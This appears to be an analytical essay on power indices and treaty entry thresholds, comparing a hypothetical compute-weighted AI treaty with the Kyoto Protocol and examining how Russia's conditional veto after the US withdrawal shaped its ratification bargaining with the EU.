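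The objection about proposals is harder to answer for treaties, because an entry threshold starts to matter once negotiators have settled the text. By then the United States may have obtained most of what it wanted or removed what it could not accept. The indices measure power over whether the finished text takes effect, so they do not capture this earlier influence over its content.

### Are all coalitions equally likely?

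Albert (2003), in *The Voting Power Approach*, criticized power indices on philosophical grounds. He called the theory behind them "a branch of probability theory" that political scientists could safely ignore, because it makes no testable claims about politics. He also rejected its basic assumption that, when nothing is known about the voters, all coalitions are equally likely. He argued that one could just as well assume that every number of yes votes is equally likely.

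Felsenthal and Machover (2003) answer in *The voting power approach* with the example of a committee of 20. All 20 members can vote yes in only one way, but they can split ten to ten in 184,756 ways, so someone who knew nothing about the members or the issue would be foolish to consider both outcomes equally likely. They concede that treating unknown cases as equally likely leads to contradictions when there are infinitely many cases, but hold that it is safe when there are finitely many distinct ones.

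The alternative is less odd than they make it sound. Napel points out that the Shapley–Shubik index also follows from assuming that all voters share one probability of voting yes and that any value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which also makes every number of yes votes equally likely. This assumption fits voters who react to a proposal in similar ways, as governments might if a serious AI accident made all of them more willing to ratify. Whether it is more realistic than Penrose's coin tosses, which assume that governments decide independently, depends on the treaty.

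The choice affects some of the results at 80 percent but not others. If every number of ratifiers from zero to five is equally likely, China's power to prevent falls from 0.33 to 0.16, and each bloc's falls from 0.17 to 0.08. The American figure stays at 1 under any assumption about likelihood that gives the treaty some chance of entering into force, because no coalition can win without the United States. The zeros for everyone else at 50 and 67 percent also hold under any such assumption. Leech likewise observes that Luxembourg's lack of power follows from arithmetic, without any assumption about behaviour.

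The assumption that each state is as likely to join as to stay out distorts the results most when there are many small states. In the climate treaty modelled by Le Tensorer and Merlin, the United States had a power to prevent of 0.998 at a threshold of 65 percent, although the other countries held 81 percent of the weight and could have met the threshold without it. With more than 180 countries and equal odds for each, large coalitions are so rare that almost none of those that meet the threshold could do so without the United States. Yet the UN climate convention has more than 180 parties. If nearly every state is willing to join a treaty, its entry into force depends much less on a state without a veto than this figure suggests.

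For the same reason, the percentage of coalitions that win, known as Coleman's power to act, is not the probability that a treaty will enter into force. In the five-player example, it falls from 50 percent at a threshold of 67 percent to 37.5 percent at 80 percent, which gives a rough idea of how much more agreement the higher threshold demands. Felsenthal and Machover did use the measure to predict that an EU Council of 27 members would tend to get stuck under the Treaty of Nice, because the treaty's rules would make its power to act so low. Coleman wrote that his analysis provides no basis for predicting behaviour, though it can feed into predictions.

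### Ratification compared with a vote

Ratification fits the standard power indices better than many real votes do in one respect. The indices allow only yes and no, and Felsenthal and Machover complain that writers have carelessly applied them to bodies where abstaining has its own effect, such as the UN Security Council. Under an entry threshold, abstaining has the same effect as voting no, because a state that opposes the treaty and a state whose parliament has not yet considered it both add nothing to the total.

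The difference in timing is more serious. Council members vote at about the same time and the result stands, whereas states ratify over years, can see who has already joined, and can still join later if they have stayed out. The Banzhaf and Coleman measures depend only on which states are in and which are out at the end. The Shapley–Shubik index at least has states join one by one. Napel describes an interpretation many readers have given it, in which the keenest states join first and the pivotal state is the least enthusiastic of those whose support is needed, so the others must win it over with concessions.

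This resembles ratification, except that the index assumes every order is equally likely, while states can choose when to ratify. At 80 percent, the United States can guarantee that it is pivotal by waiting until China or two of the blocs have joined. If it goes first, it can no longer be pivotal, and only China and the blocs are left to supply the missing 8 percent. China would then be pivotal in half of the remaining orders and each bloc in a sixth. Across all orders, China is pivotal in 15 percent. Both the United States and China therefore have a reason to let others go first, which an index that treats every order as equally likely cannot represent. As Felsenthal and Machover recall, Shapley and Shubik had warned that their orders were "just a convenient conceptual device".

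In the influence models, a decision also binds the voters who opposed it, but a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. China might refuse to ratify at an 80 percent threshold in the hope that the United States and two blocs will bring the treaty into force anyway, which would limit its rivals but not China. The indices would count this refusal as a failed attempt to block the treaty, even though China would have got what it wanted.

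The same difference changes the meaning of the 100 percent that the United States scores at thresholds of 50 and 67. The shareholder with 51 percent of a company can impose a decision on the other two. The United States, with 72 percent of the compute, can bring the treaty into force by itself, but if nobody else has ratified, the treaty binds only the United States. The score therefore greatly overstates its power to initiate. Its power to prevent is the same as it would be in a vote, because if the United States refuses to ratify, the treaty will not bind the other four even if they all ratify.

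## How did Russia come to decide whether the Kyoto Protocol took effect?

Russia could decide whether the Kyoto Protocol took effect because the United States refused in 2001 to ratify it. Neither country alone had a veto under the protocol's share threshold, but without the United States, the remaining states could not reach the threshold unless Russia ratified. This gave Russia a conditional veto. Russia ratified in November 2004, and the protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

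### The double trigger in Article 25

The protocol set emission limits for the industrialised countries listed in Annex I of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). The list includes Russia and other formerly communist states. Developing countries could join the protocol, but it set no limits for them.

Under Article 25 of the official text published by the UNFCCC, the Kyoto Protocol enters into force on the ninetieth day after two conditions are met. At least 55 parties to the convention must ratify it, and they must include Annex I countries that together produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The European Union's own ratification does not count in addition to those of its member states.

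The share threshold is based only on the 1990 emissions that governments had reported by the day the protocol was adopted. The shares below come from the UNFCCC's table of these figures, which covers 34 countries and totals 13.7 billion tonnes. The EU is a single entry because its 15 members at the time ratified together.

| Party | Share (percent) | Left if it alone stays out | Left if the United States stays out too |
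|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36.1 | 63.9 | – |
| European Union (15 members) | 24.2 | 75.8 | 39.7 |
| Russia | 17.4 | 82.6 | 46.5 |
| Japan | 8.5 | 91.5 | 55.3 |
| Canada | 3.3 | 96.7 | 60.6 |
| Australia | 2.1 | 97.9 | 61.8 |
| Fourteen others together | 8.3 | 91.7 | 55.6 |

No country could block the protocol alone, because a veto required more than 45 percent of emissions and the largest emitter, the United States, had 36.1 percent. Kyoto's drafters could therefore require a majority of emissions without giving the United States a veto. The drafters of a compute-weighted AI treaty could not do the same with compute, because the present American share of AI compute is twice its share of emissions under Kyoto.

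### How the negotiators arrived at 55 percent

The negotiators considered the American share of emissions when they chose the threshold. *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge 2000), a history of the text written for the UNFCCC, shows that the first proposals differed widely. Switzerland wanted a simple count of 20 ratifications, and the small island states wanted 30. The United States preferred a threshold based on a percentage of global emissions. Norway suggested requiring both 50 ratifications and 75 percent of Annex I emissions, while Iran and its allies wanted every Annex I country to ratify first.

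By the time of the Kyoto conference in December 1997, most delegations accepted a double trigger but disagreed about the numbers. Japan and Canada wanted the emissions threshold set at 75 percent, and the developing countries wanted no more than 50. The chairman, the Argentine diplomat Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, insisted on a footnote warning ministers that 75 percent would give one party a veto. That party was the United States, though the footnote did not name it. Estrada then proposed 60 percent, and later 55 to reduce the blocking power of any one or two countries. In the last session Canada still wanted 65 percent and Japan 60, but Estrada ruled that there was no consensus for changing the 55 percent figure.

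The following table shows what each of these thresholds would have meant, again with the EU as one party.

| Threshold (percent) | American veto? | Allowance left if the United States refuses | Parties with a conditional veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | no | 13.9 | EU, Russia |
| 55 | no | 8.9 | EU, Russia |
| 60 | no | 3.9 | EU, Russia, Japan |
| 65 | yes | none | the treaty cannot enter into force |
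| 75 | yes | none | the treaty cannot enter into force |

Canada's final proposal would have let the United States stop the protocol, because any threshold above 63.9 percent gave it a veto. Estrada's figure prevented that but gave Russia a veto if the United States refused to ratify, as even a threshold of 50 percent would have. Only a threshold of 46.5 percent or lower would have allowed the protocol to take effect without either country.

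Depledge adds that any two of the United States, the EU and Russia could still have blocked the protocol together. The official shares support this only for the two pairs that include the United States. The EU and Russia held a combined 41.6 percent, so the other countries could have reached 58.4 percent without them.

### The arithmetic after the American withdrawal

President George W. Bush withdrew American support in March 2001. The protocol could take effect only if the countries that ratified it accounted for at least 55 percent of the counted emissions, so countries with up to 45 percent could stay out. The United States accounted for 36.1 percent, which left 8.9 percent, and Russia's share was nearly twice that. If every country except the United States and Russia ratified, the total would reach only 46.5 percent.

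The EU gained a conditional veto at the same moment, with a larger share than Russia's. It had little use for the veto because it was leading the effort to bring the protocol into force, and nobody seriously expected it to refuse to ratify. Russia's intentions were much less certain.

The fixed 1990 figures helped Russia too. Its economy had collapsed with the Soviet Union, and by 1999 its emissions were 38 percent below their 1990 level, according to Douma and Ratsiborinskaya's *The Russian Federation and the Kyoto Protocol*. Its treaty weight stayed at 17.4 percent. If Russia's entry in the table had fallen by 38 percent and the others had not changed, its share would have been about 12 percent. Russia could still have blocked the treaty from taking effect, because the American share would have risen to about 39 percent and left an allowance of only 6 points for other absences.

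Depledge explains that negotiators fixed the figures using governments' own reports so that nobody could challenge the numbers later. Four countries with emission limits under the protocol (Croatia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Ukraine) had not reported in time, so they added nothing to the share total. Ukraine's absence mattered most because it was a large emitter.

### Was Japan necessary as well?

The American withdrawal left 8.9 percentage points to spare, and Japan accounted for 8.5, so the protocol could take effect without Japan only if almost everybody else joined. According to India Environment Portal's *The numbers game* (July 2001), even if the EU, Switzerland, Norway, Russia and the formerly communist states of central and eastern Europe joined, the protocol would still need either Japan, or Canada and Australia, or Canada and Ukraine. Relying on Ukraine would have required all countries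 to agree to count its late figures.

If Japan had refused to ratify, Canada and Australia would have brought the total to 55.1 percent, and New Zealand and the smallest emitters could have added another 0.2 points. The total would have been so close to the 55 percent threshold that even Hungary, with 0.5 percent of emissions, could have blocked the treaty from taking effect.

Australia's refusal did make Japan necessary. Without the United States and Australia, the allowance fell to 6.8 points, less than Japan's share, so the other countries could reach only 53.2 percent without Japan. Japan therefore had a veto as long as Australia stayed out, and Australia did not ratify until 12 December 2007. Japan gave up the veto by ratifying on 4 June 2002, two and a half years before Russia.

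### Why the power indices rated Russia low

Two groups of researchers calculated how much power Article 25 gave each country before any had refused to ratify. Wagner and Höhne (2001), in *Influence of national governments for or against the entry into force*, used the Banzhaf index and found that the United States had a larger share of voting power than of emissions, while every other Annex I country had a smaller one.

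Le Tensorer and Merlin report figures that count only emissions. They leave out the requirement for 55 ratifications because enough countries ratified quickly to meet it. Their work goes back to an earlier study by Lahrach and colleagues, which used an approximation developed by Dennis Leech. Even 34 countries can form about 17 billion coalitions, so Leech's method works through the combinations of only the largest players and uses a bell curve to estimate the weight the smaller ones contribute.

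| Country | Weight (percent) | Normalised Banzhaf index (percent) | Power relative to weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35.0 | 50.8 | 1.45 |
| Russia | 16.6 | 9.2 | 0.56 |
| Japan | 7.8 | 6.5 | 0.83 |
| Germany | 7.1 | 5.9 | 0.83 |
| Canada | 3.3 | 2.7 | 0.82 |
| Australia | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.83 |

On this measure, Russia had less than a tenth of the power, the lowest share of any country relative to its weight, even though its ratification would decide whether the protocol took effect. The United States had half of the power, but its refusal to ratify did not stop the protocol.

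Le Tensorer and Merlin's weights differ slightly from those in Article 25. They include Ukraine, at 4.9 percent, and their figures for the Netherlands, the Czech Republic and Switzerland look ten times too small. Neither problem explains Russia's low score, because in a rough calculation with the official shares, the United States is decisive almost six times as often as Russia, compared with 5.5 times in their results.

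Russia scored low because the index averages over all the choices that other countries might make, and Russia had a veto only if the United States refused to ratify. Suppose each of the other 32 countries in the official table tosses a coin to decide whether to ratify. If the United States ratifies, the rest must supply 18.9 percentage points. They usually do so without Russia, so Russia's choice decides the outcome in only about 28 percent of cases.

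If the United States refuses, Russia has a veto, but its choice decides the outcome even less often, in fewer than 2 percent of cases. The protocol then needs ratification by Russia and by other countries holding 37.6 of the remaining 46.5 points. If each country decides by coin toss, that many hardly ever ratify, so the protocol usually fails whatever Russia does. On the Banzhaf measure, a veto therefore gives a country little power when too few others are likely to ratify.

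In reality, almost all the other countries wanted the protocol to take effect. Russia's strength after 2001 came from the United States refusing to ratify while Europe, Japan, Canada and others were willing to. Coleman's power to prevent action measures this change better because it counts only coalitions that meet the threshold. Based on the official shares, Russia was critical to about 17 percent of these coalitions before any country had refused, and to all of them once the United States was out.

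The same calculation gives the United States a power to prevent of about 0.98, which is nearly a veto. The protocol still took effect without the United States, because the coalition that formed was among the roughly 2 percent of winning coalitions that did not need it.

Lahrach and colleagues also concluded that Russia and Japan both gained power when the United States left. Japan gained even though it had no conditional veto while Australia might still ratify, because the other countries could do without Japan only if nearly all of them joined. When all coalitions count equally, that possibility is so rare that Japan is almost as necessary as Russia.

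They also found that the EU offset some of the American advantage by acting as a single bloc. In the figures Le Tensorer and Merlin cite, this lowers the American score from 50.8 to 41.4 percent.

### A successor treaty for all countries

A treaty that weighted every country's emissions might have put another state in Russia's position. In the successor to Kyoto that Le Tensorer and Merlin simulated, the United States has 19.2 percent of the weight, China 14.0, Russia 6.5 and India 5.4.

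| Measure | Threshold 55 | Threshold 60 | Threshold 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: normalised Banzhaf (percent) | 22.7 | 22.3 | 17.3 |
| United States: power to prevent | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.998 |
| China: normalised Banzhaf (percent) | 13.7 | 17.7 | 16.4 |
| China: power to prevent | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Russia: normalised Banzhaf (percent) | 6.1 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| Russia: power to prevent | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

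The American score is less than half what it was under Kyoto, mainly because China and other developing countries now have weight. Raising the threshold lowers the score further but brings the United States closer to a veto.

The simulation overstates how easily the largest emitters could block the treaty, because it gives every country even odds of refusing. With a 65 percent threshold, if the United States refused, countries holding up to another 15.8 points could also refuse without blocking entry into force. China's share is smaller than that, so no country would gain a conditional veto. If the United States and China both refused, the rest could still reach 66.7 percent. For a treaty with wide support, spreading the weight over all countries would have protected against a single holdout much better than Article 25 did.

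Treating the EU's 25 members as one player changes the American score only slightly, to 21.3 percent at a threshold of 55 percent, but it makes entry into force harder. The American power to initiate action falls from 0.46 to 0.37, and the two Coleman measures together imply that the share of coalitions that win falls from about 34 to 28 percent. These results are approximate. At thresholds of 60 and 65 percent, the method put the American power to prevent action above 1, which is impossible, and Le Tensorer and Merlin replaced it with 0.9999.

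### From the American withdrawal to entry into force

The count condition was easy to meet. Iceland became the 55th party on 23 May 2002, according to the United Nations treaty register. Only three of those 55, Romania, the Czech Republic and Iceland, appeared in the emissions table, and together they accounted for 2.5 percent of its total. By March 2003 there were 105 ratifications, but they covered only 43.9 percent of those emissions, according to *Political History of the Kyoto Protocol* (2003).

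Russia promised in October 2001 to work with the EU towards early ratification. At the Johannesburg summit in September 2002, Prime Minister Mikhail Kasyanov said that Russia would ratify very soon, but a deputy economy minister, Mukhamed Tsikanov, warned there that it might not, because it had no economic interest in the protocol. A year later Moscow hosted a climate conference that was meant to be the first meeting of the protocol's parties, but the protocol was not yet in force because Russia had not ratified it. President Vladimir Putin gave no date for ratification.

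Russia's delay also made it the pivotal ratifier. If Russia had joined in June 2002 and every other country had ratified when it did, the total would have reached 54.9 percent that October, and Poland's 3.0 percent would have carried it over the threshold on 13 December. Poland would have had no veto, since Canada ratified four days later and could have taken its place. Because Russia waited, only Russia and the United States could supply the missing 10.6 points.

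Putin promised faster progress toward ratification in May 2004, after the EU made concessions in talks on Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. Russia handed over its ratification that November at a ceremony in Nairobi. The protocol became binding on 128 parties ninety days later, according to UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*.

The last column below adds up the official emission shares of the countries that had ratified by each date.

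| Date | Event | Ratifiers' share (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2001 | The United States withdraws its support | 1.2 |
| 3 October 2001 | Russia and the EU announce that they will work for early ratification | 1.2 |
| 23 May 2002 | Iceland becomes the 55th party | 2.5 |
| 31 May 2002 | The EU, its 15 members and Slovakia ratify | 27.4 |
| 4 June 2002 | Japan ratifies | 36.0 |
| 17 December 2002 | Canada ratifies | 43.9 |
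| 29 September 2003 | Putin opens the Moscow conference without setting a date | 44.4 |
| 21 May 2004 | Putin promises to speed up ratification | 44.4 |
| 22 October 2004 | The Duma, the lower house of parliament, approves the protocol by 334 votes to 73 | 44.4 |
| 4 November 2004 | Putin gives his approval | 44.4 |
| 18 November 2004 | Russia deposits its ratification | 61.8 |
| 16 February 2005 | The protocol enters into force | 61.8 |

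## What did Russia obtain for ratifying, and was the threshold the reason?

Russia gained four things from the Kyoto negotiations: a large surplus of emission rights, the freedom to sell it, a bigger allowance for the carbon its forests absorb, and easier terms for joining the World Trade Organization (WTO). It had the surplus before it had a veto. Russia got the bigger forest allowance because of the conditional veto it gained in 2001, but the allowance proved almost worthless. The veto probably also helped Russia get the trade terms, which mattered more.

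| Gain | Date | Size | Conditional veto at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emission limit at the 1990 level | December 1997 | Surplus of about 260 million tonnes of carbon a year, projected for the former Soviet states together | No |
| Free trade in emission rights | July 2001 | The EU gives up its demand for a ceiling on purchases | Yes |
| Larger forest allowance | November 2001 | From 17.63 to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year | Yes |
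| EU consent to Russia's WTO entry | May 2004 | Gas price for Russian industry of $49–57 per thousand cubic metres by 2010, instead of over $100 | Yes |

### Surplus emission rights

The protocol gave each industrialised country emission rights for 2008 to 2012 and let it sell any it did not need. Russia's limit was its 1990 level, and its emissions had since fallen so far that it was likely to have many rights left over. Critics call such rights "hot air", because a buyer can use them to emit more without the seller cutting anything. Löschel and Zhang (2002), in *The Economic and Environmental Implications of the US Repudiation*, projected a surplus of 260 million tonnes of carbon in 2010 for the former Soviet states with emission limits, equal to 44 percent of their expected emissions.

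Negotiators agreed on Russia's limit in December 1997, when no state had a veto. The US Senate had voted that July against any climate treaty without commitments for developing countries, so an American refusal to ratify was foreseeable. But European negotiators thought the vote was a bargaining tactic, according to the political scientists McLean and Stone in *The Kyoto Protocol*. The surplus is therefore hard to attribute to a veto, since nobody expected Russia to have one.

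The American withdrawal, which gave Russia its veto, also ruined the market for the surplus. The United States would have been the largest buyer. Löschel and Zhang estimated what each region would pay to cut its own emissions in 2010 and worked out the resulting price of emission rights:

| Scenario | Price (dollars per tonne of carbon) | Rights sold (million tonnes of carbon) | Former Soviet states' yearly income (billion dollars) |
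|---|---|---|---|
| The United States takes part, sellers compete | 41 | 482 | about 16, before the cost of extra cuts |
| The United States stays out, sellers compete | 0 | 298 | 0 |
| The United States stays out, sellers form a cartel | 66 | 126 | 4.8 |

Without the United States, the remaining buyers needed 298 million tonnes of emission rights, while the former Soviet states and Eastern Europe had 352 million tonnes unused, including forest credits. If the sellers competed, the price would fall to zero. To keep the price up, they would have to sell only about a third of their surplus. Even then, the former Soviet states would earn less than a third of what they could have earned with the United States in the market. The $4.8 billion figure also assumes that they and Eastern Europe evenly split the gains from cooperating.

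Estimates for Russia alone fell just as sharply. In 2001 analysts expected it to earn between $4 billion and $35 billion a year from its emission rights. By 2004, *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol* (Henry and Sundstrom 2007) reports, a British consultancy put the figure between $150 million and $2 billion. According to *Russia* (Buchner and Dall'Olio 2004), a study of the country's internal debate, deputy minister Tsikanov blamed the American position for the doubts he expressed in Johannesburg. The American exit had made Russia's ratification necessary but removed most of the money Russia could earn from the protocol itself, which gave Moscow a strong reason to seek compensation elsewhere.

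### The forest allowance

Growing forests absorb carbon dioxide, and the protocol did not settle how much of this a country could count towards its limit. The EU wanted to allow little. It also wanted countries to make at least half of their required cuts at home, which would have restricted sales of Russia's surplus. The United States and its negotiating partners opposed both restrictions, and the dispute was one reason a conference in The Hague failed in November 2000.

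Eight months later in Bonn, with the United States out, the EU gave way on both points. The Bonn agreement let countries trade emission rights without a ceiling and capped the credits each could claim for managing its forests. Russia's cap was 17.63 million tonnes of carbon a year. Almost all the other countries considered the agreement final, but Russia demanded more at the next conference, in Marrakesh in November 2001, and the others agreed to raise its cap to 33 million tonnes.

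The increase of 15.37 million tonnes a year comes to 77 million tonnes of carbon over five years, or about 280 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. It accounts for the whole rise in all countries' combined forest caps, from 83 to 98 million tonnes a year. Excluding the unused American cap of 28 million tonnes, Russia's share of the total rose from about a third to almost half.

Löschel and Zhang attribute the increase to Russia's stronger bargaining position after the American withdrawal. Böhringer and Vogt, in *The Dismantling of a Breakthrough*, make the same argument about the Bonn concessions, but they point out that Japan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could also stop the protocol by staying out together. These countries also wanted generous forest credits. The credits reduced Canada's required cuts in 2010 from 47 to 32 million tonnes, and Japan's from 77 to 64.

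A country therefore did not need a veto to do well in Bonn. The Marrakesh increase is better evidence that Russia's veto mattered, because only Russia's cap rose and the other governments had wanted to keep the caps unchanged. But Russia had the same veto in July, when it accepted a cap of 17.63 million tonnes. The veto made Russia's later demand hard to refuse, but Russia still had to show it was willing to use the veto.

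The extra 15.37 million tonnes Russia won were worth very little. Without them, the sellers in Löschel and Zhang's model would still have had about 337 million tonnes to offer buyers who needed 298 million, so the price would have been zero either way. A cartel that sold only 126 million tonnes would have had even less use for the extra. The larger cap could benefit Russia only if it could save emission rights for a later period, or if its emissions grew much faster than most economists expected.

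### The trade deal of May 2004

Russia had applied to join the WTO in 1993. Each of the 148 members could demand its own agreement with an applicant, and all of them had to consent before the applicant could join (DW, *Russia's WTO Ambitions*, 2004). The EU could therefore block Russia's entry indefinitely, while Russia could indefinitely keep the Kyoto Protocol from entering into force.

The main dispute between Russia and the EU was about natural gas. Russian industry paid barely a quarter of the price that European customers paid for Russian gas, and the EU regarded the difference as an unfair subsidy. The EU also wanted other companies to have access to Russia's pipelines. The state company Gazprom had a monopoly on gas exports. European Sources Online's *Russia toughens stance on energy prices* (2003) reports that in October 2003 Russia told EU trade commissioner Pascal Lamy it would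 not give up this monopoly to join the WTO.

On 21 May 2004 Lamy and the Russian economy minister, German Gref, signed an agreement in Moscow. Russia promised to raise the gas price for its industry from around $30 per thousand cubic metres to between $49 and $57 by the end of 2010, as *The Economist* reported a week later. The EU had wanted the price to match the export price of more than $100. Russia also got until 2007 to open its telephone market and until 2013 to reform the fees it charged foreign airlines for flying over its territory.

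Lamy admitted a few days later that the EU had not got everything it wanted. Its banks and insurers still could not open branches freely in Russia, and Gazprom kept its monopoly, according to Agence Europe's *Lamy regrets Russia's refusal to open up its banking and insurance market* (2004). McLean and Stone note the irony that raising Russian gas prices to world levels would have reduced the country's emissions much more than the Kyoto Protocol could.

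President Vladimir Putin linked the agreement to Kyoto at the summit where the two ministers signed it. "The EU has met us halfway in talks over the WTO," DW quoted him as saying, and he added that this was bound to improve Russia's attitude to the protocol. He promised faster ratification but gave no date.

Several people had anticipated such an exchange. In January 2004 the EU commissioner Günter Verheugen told a German parliamentary committee that Russia seemed to want a political package in which it would ratify Kyoto and face lower demands over the WTO. Douma and Ratsiborinskaya take this as a sign that Moscow's hostility to the protocol was a bargaining strategy. In April the economist Åslund's *Kyoto could be Russia's ticket to Europe* (2004) recommended that Putin offer ratification and higher gas prices in return for the EU's consent. Shortly before the summit, possibly the day before,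 Putin's envoy to the EU, Sergei Yastrzhembsky, said that ratification would depend on how well Russia's interests fared elsewhere, and gave the WTO as an example.

EU officials nevertheless told *The Economist* that the Russians had never raised Kyoto as a bargaining chip. This may be literally true. Alexander Golub, an economist at the American group Environmental Defense, told Henry and Sundstrom that his organisation had acted as a go-between, suggesting to the European Commission that Russia might ratify if the EU stopped insisting on world-level gas prices. Golub had an interest in presenting his group as influential, but if his account is accurate, the two sides could have reached an understanding that neither had formally proposed.

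It is harder to tell how much the EU gave up because of Kyoto. Åslund thought the EU's demand on gas was weak anyway. Russia argued that it went beyond WTO rules, and the EU had not fully opened its own gas market either. The EU also wanted Russia in the WTO for its own reasons. In April 2004, Agence Europe reported, Commission president Romano Prodi called Russian membership a priority and expected it by the end of the year. The EU might have settled for similar terms without Kyoto, only later. At most, Russia's veto could account for the whole gap between a gas price of about $50 and one of more than $100.

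Russian experts writing in the journal *Russia in Global Affairs* complained that the need for a WTO agreement had forced Moscow into concessions, including ratification. Their complaint is consistent with the European account, since each government had something the other wanted. But it shows that the EU's power over WTO entry also put pressure on Russia, so the terms cannot be the result of Russia's veto alone.

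### Mixed signals from Moscow

Before the trade deal, Russian officials repeatedly promised ratification and cast doubt on it. At the Moscow climate conference in September 2003, Putin joked that a warmer Russia would spend less on fur coats, but he also mentioned the danger of droughts and floods. That December, a senior Kremlin aide said that Russia could not ratify the protocol in its current form. An official from the economics ministry soon contradicted him, and two weeks later a deputy foreign minister said that Russia was adapting its laws to the protocol, as Sawin recounts in *Russia agonizes over the Kyoto Protocol*.

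The most persistent opponent was Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov. He predicted that Russia would double its economy within a decade, exceed its 1990 emissions and have to buy emission rights instead of selling them. He claimed that Russia would have to hold growth to 1.25 percent a year to stay within its limit. Economists at Environmental Defense replied that even a doubled economy would use only 86 percent of Russia's emission rights in 2012. Illarionov had assumed that emissions would grow twice as fast as the economy, but they rose by only 11 percent between 1999 and 2004, while the economy grew by 30 percent between 1998 and 2003.

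Henry and Sundstrom, who interviewed 14 people in Moscow and Washington, argue that Putin deliberately let this dispute continue because other governments had a reason to offer Russia something as long as they were unsure it would ratify. McLean and Stone cite a supporting remark by Valerii Bogomolov, a senior member of Putin's party, who said the president had told him Russia would probably have to adopt the protocol at some point, "but neither soon, nor quickly".

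Henry and Sundstrom also think Russia's international standing mattered. European leaders pressed Putin personally, and French president Jacques Chirac told him that ratification would give Russia's partnership with Europe more legitimacy. Gref said shortly before ratification that the Kremlin saw it mainly as a gesture to improve the country's image. But Henry and Sundstrom doubt that image alone can explain the decision, because Putin could have improved it sooner by ratifying in 2002.

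That argument is weakened because the delay has other possible causes. Putin also wanted good relations with the United States, and a Greenpeace campaigner noticed that he became more hesitant after meeting President Bush in 2003. Aleksei Kokorin of the environmental group WWF-Russia thought that Putin just moved slowly and wanted to be sure that Illarionov was wrong. Both explanations fit the delay as well as bargaining does, but they fit its end less well. Putin promised to speed up ratification on the day of the trade deal, when there was no obvious news about the climate debate or American policy.

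Opposition at home could also have held Putin back, and the foreign concessions might then have helped win over domestic groups. Buchner and Dall'Olio reconstructed Russia's internal process because they thought earlier accounts had neglected these groups. They found that several groups mattered but the president had the key role.

The details Henry and Sundstrom collected support the same conclusion. Business was divided. The electricity company RAO UES, Gazprom and the main employers' union favoured ratification, while the mining company Norilsk Nickel and the oil company Yukos opposed it. The economics ministry became less supportive of the protocol in 2002 when it realised that the energy ministry might run the programme. Most of the public had no opinion. In a 2003 survey that concentrated on remote towns, 81 percent of respondents had never heard of the protocol. Once Putin announced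 his decision in the autumn of 2004, almost every ministry supported it.

Putin therefore used domestic opposition as a reason to delay, but it could not have stopped him. Firsova and Taplin, in *A Review of Kyoto Protocol Adoption in Russia*, likewise conclude that Russia hesitated mostly because it was bargaining with the EU, and much less because of the protocol's economic effects. They found no sign that environmental motives played a role.

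### A statistical test across many countries

McLean and Stone tested whether bargaining and ratification influenced each other in general. In the "two-level game" theory of diplomacy, a government negotiates with foreign governments and its own parliament at the same time. If ratification will be difficult at home, the other governments may offer it better terms. If the theory is right, countries whose ratification is in doubt should get more generous limits, and countries with more generous limits should ratify sooner.

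To measure how generous a country's terms were, McLean and Stone took its emission limit and subtracted the emissions they projected for 2010. A positive result means the country has rights to sell, and a negative one means it has cuts to make. They calculated this for both the 1997 limits and the limits as revised in Marrakesh.

McLean and Stone then estimated how quickly countries ratified between 1997 and 2003. More generous terms had no measurable effect, but relations with the EU had a large one. At any given time, EU members that had not yet ratified were nearly three times as likely to do so as comparable countries outside the EU. Candidates for EU membership also ratified early. In a separate test on 133 countries, McLean and Stone found no sign that countries that seemed likely to ratify late had received better terms.

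They conclude that the EU drove the process, because its members ratified together and its candidates had to follow. Their example is Poland, which ratified because it wanted to join the EU. The European Commission later made Poland cut its planned emission allowances for 2005 to 2007 by 16.5 percent. Poland had no veto and needed EU membership, so it had no leverage to ask for a reward.

These results reveal little about Russia. The data end in 2003, before the trade deal and Russia's ratification. The study measures concessions only in emission rights, so it would have missed the WTO terms even with later data. An average across more than a hundred countries is also a poor way to detect a power that very few of them had.

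The test of whether expected delay brought better terms is also weak because the effect could appear in only about 35 of the 133 countries. The other 98 or so had no emission limits, and McLean and Stone set the value of their terms to zero, so expected delay could not have changed it.

One of their estimates does bear on Russia. Among the 35 countries with limits, they calculated how much better Russia's terms were than those of a country with similar characteristics, such as population, land area, economy and communist past. The advantage was 368 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year under the 1997 limits and 394 million after Marrakesh. The increase of 26 million tonnes is smaller than either figure's margin of error. By this measure, Russia had almost all of its advantage before it gained its veto.

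McLean and Stone also found that larger countries got easier terms, and they suggest this was probably because the protocol needed their ratification to enter into force. But a country's weight under the threshold depended on its carbon dioxide emissions, and among otherwise similar countries, those with higher emissions got harder terms. That may only be because large emitters had more to cut, but it gives no support to the idea that more weight under the threshold generally led to easier terms.

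McLean and Stone's statistics fit their account of Russia better than they first appear to. They describe Russia as a rare case in which a government clearly used ratification as a bargaining chip, and say the EU obtained Russia's consent through the WTO agreement. A share threshold with one conditional veto should produce this pattern, in which a single country can demand concessions for ratifying and most others cannot.

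### Why the leverage was limited

Russia gave up very little by ratifying. Its emissions in 2004 were still 30 percent below their 1990 level, and its government later forecast that they would be about 25 percent below that level at the end of 2012. Almost any concession was therefore a net gain. Other governments could see this too, which made a permanent refusal hard to believe, since Russia would have lost the chance to sell emission rights and gained nothing at home. A threat to delay was more credible, because the emission limits would apply from 2008 and governments needed time to prepare.

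The EU could also give only its own consent to Russia's WTO membership. Russia still had to reach agreements with the United States, China, Japan and others, and Washington wanted stronger action against music and video piracy. When the EU signed in May 2004, Lamy already thought Russia was unlikely to join before 2006. Russia joined on 22 August 2012, almost eight years after it ratified the protocol. The gas concession outlasted the momentum towards membership. Gazprom still had its export monopoly in December 2011, and an analyst quoted by Amos (2011), in *Russia in WTO*, expected WTO entry to change little in the gas industry.

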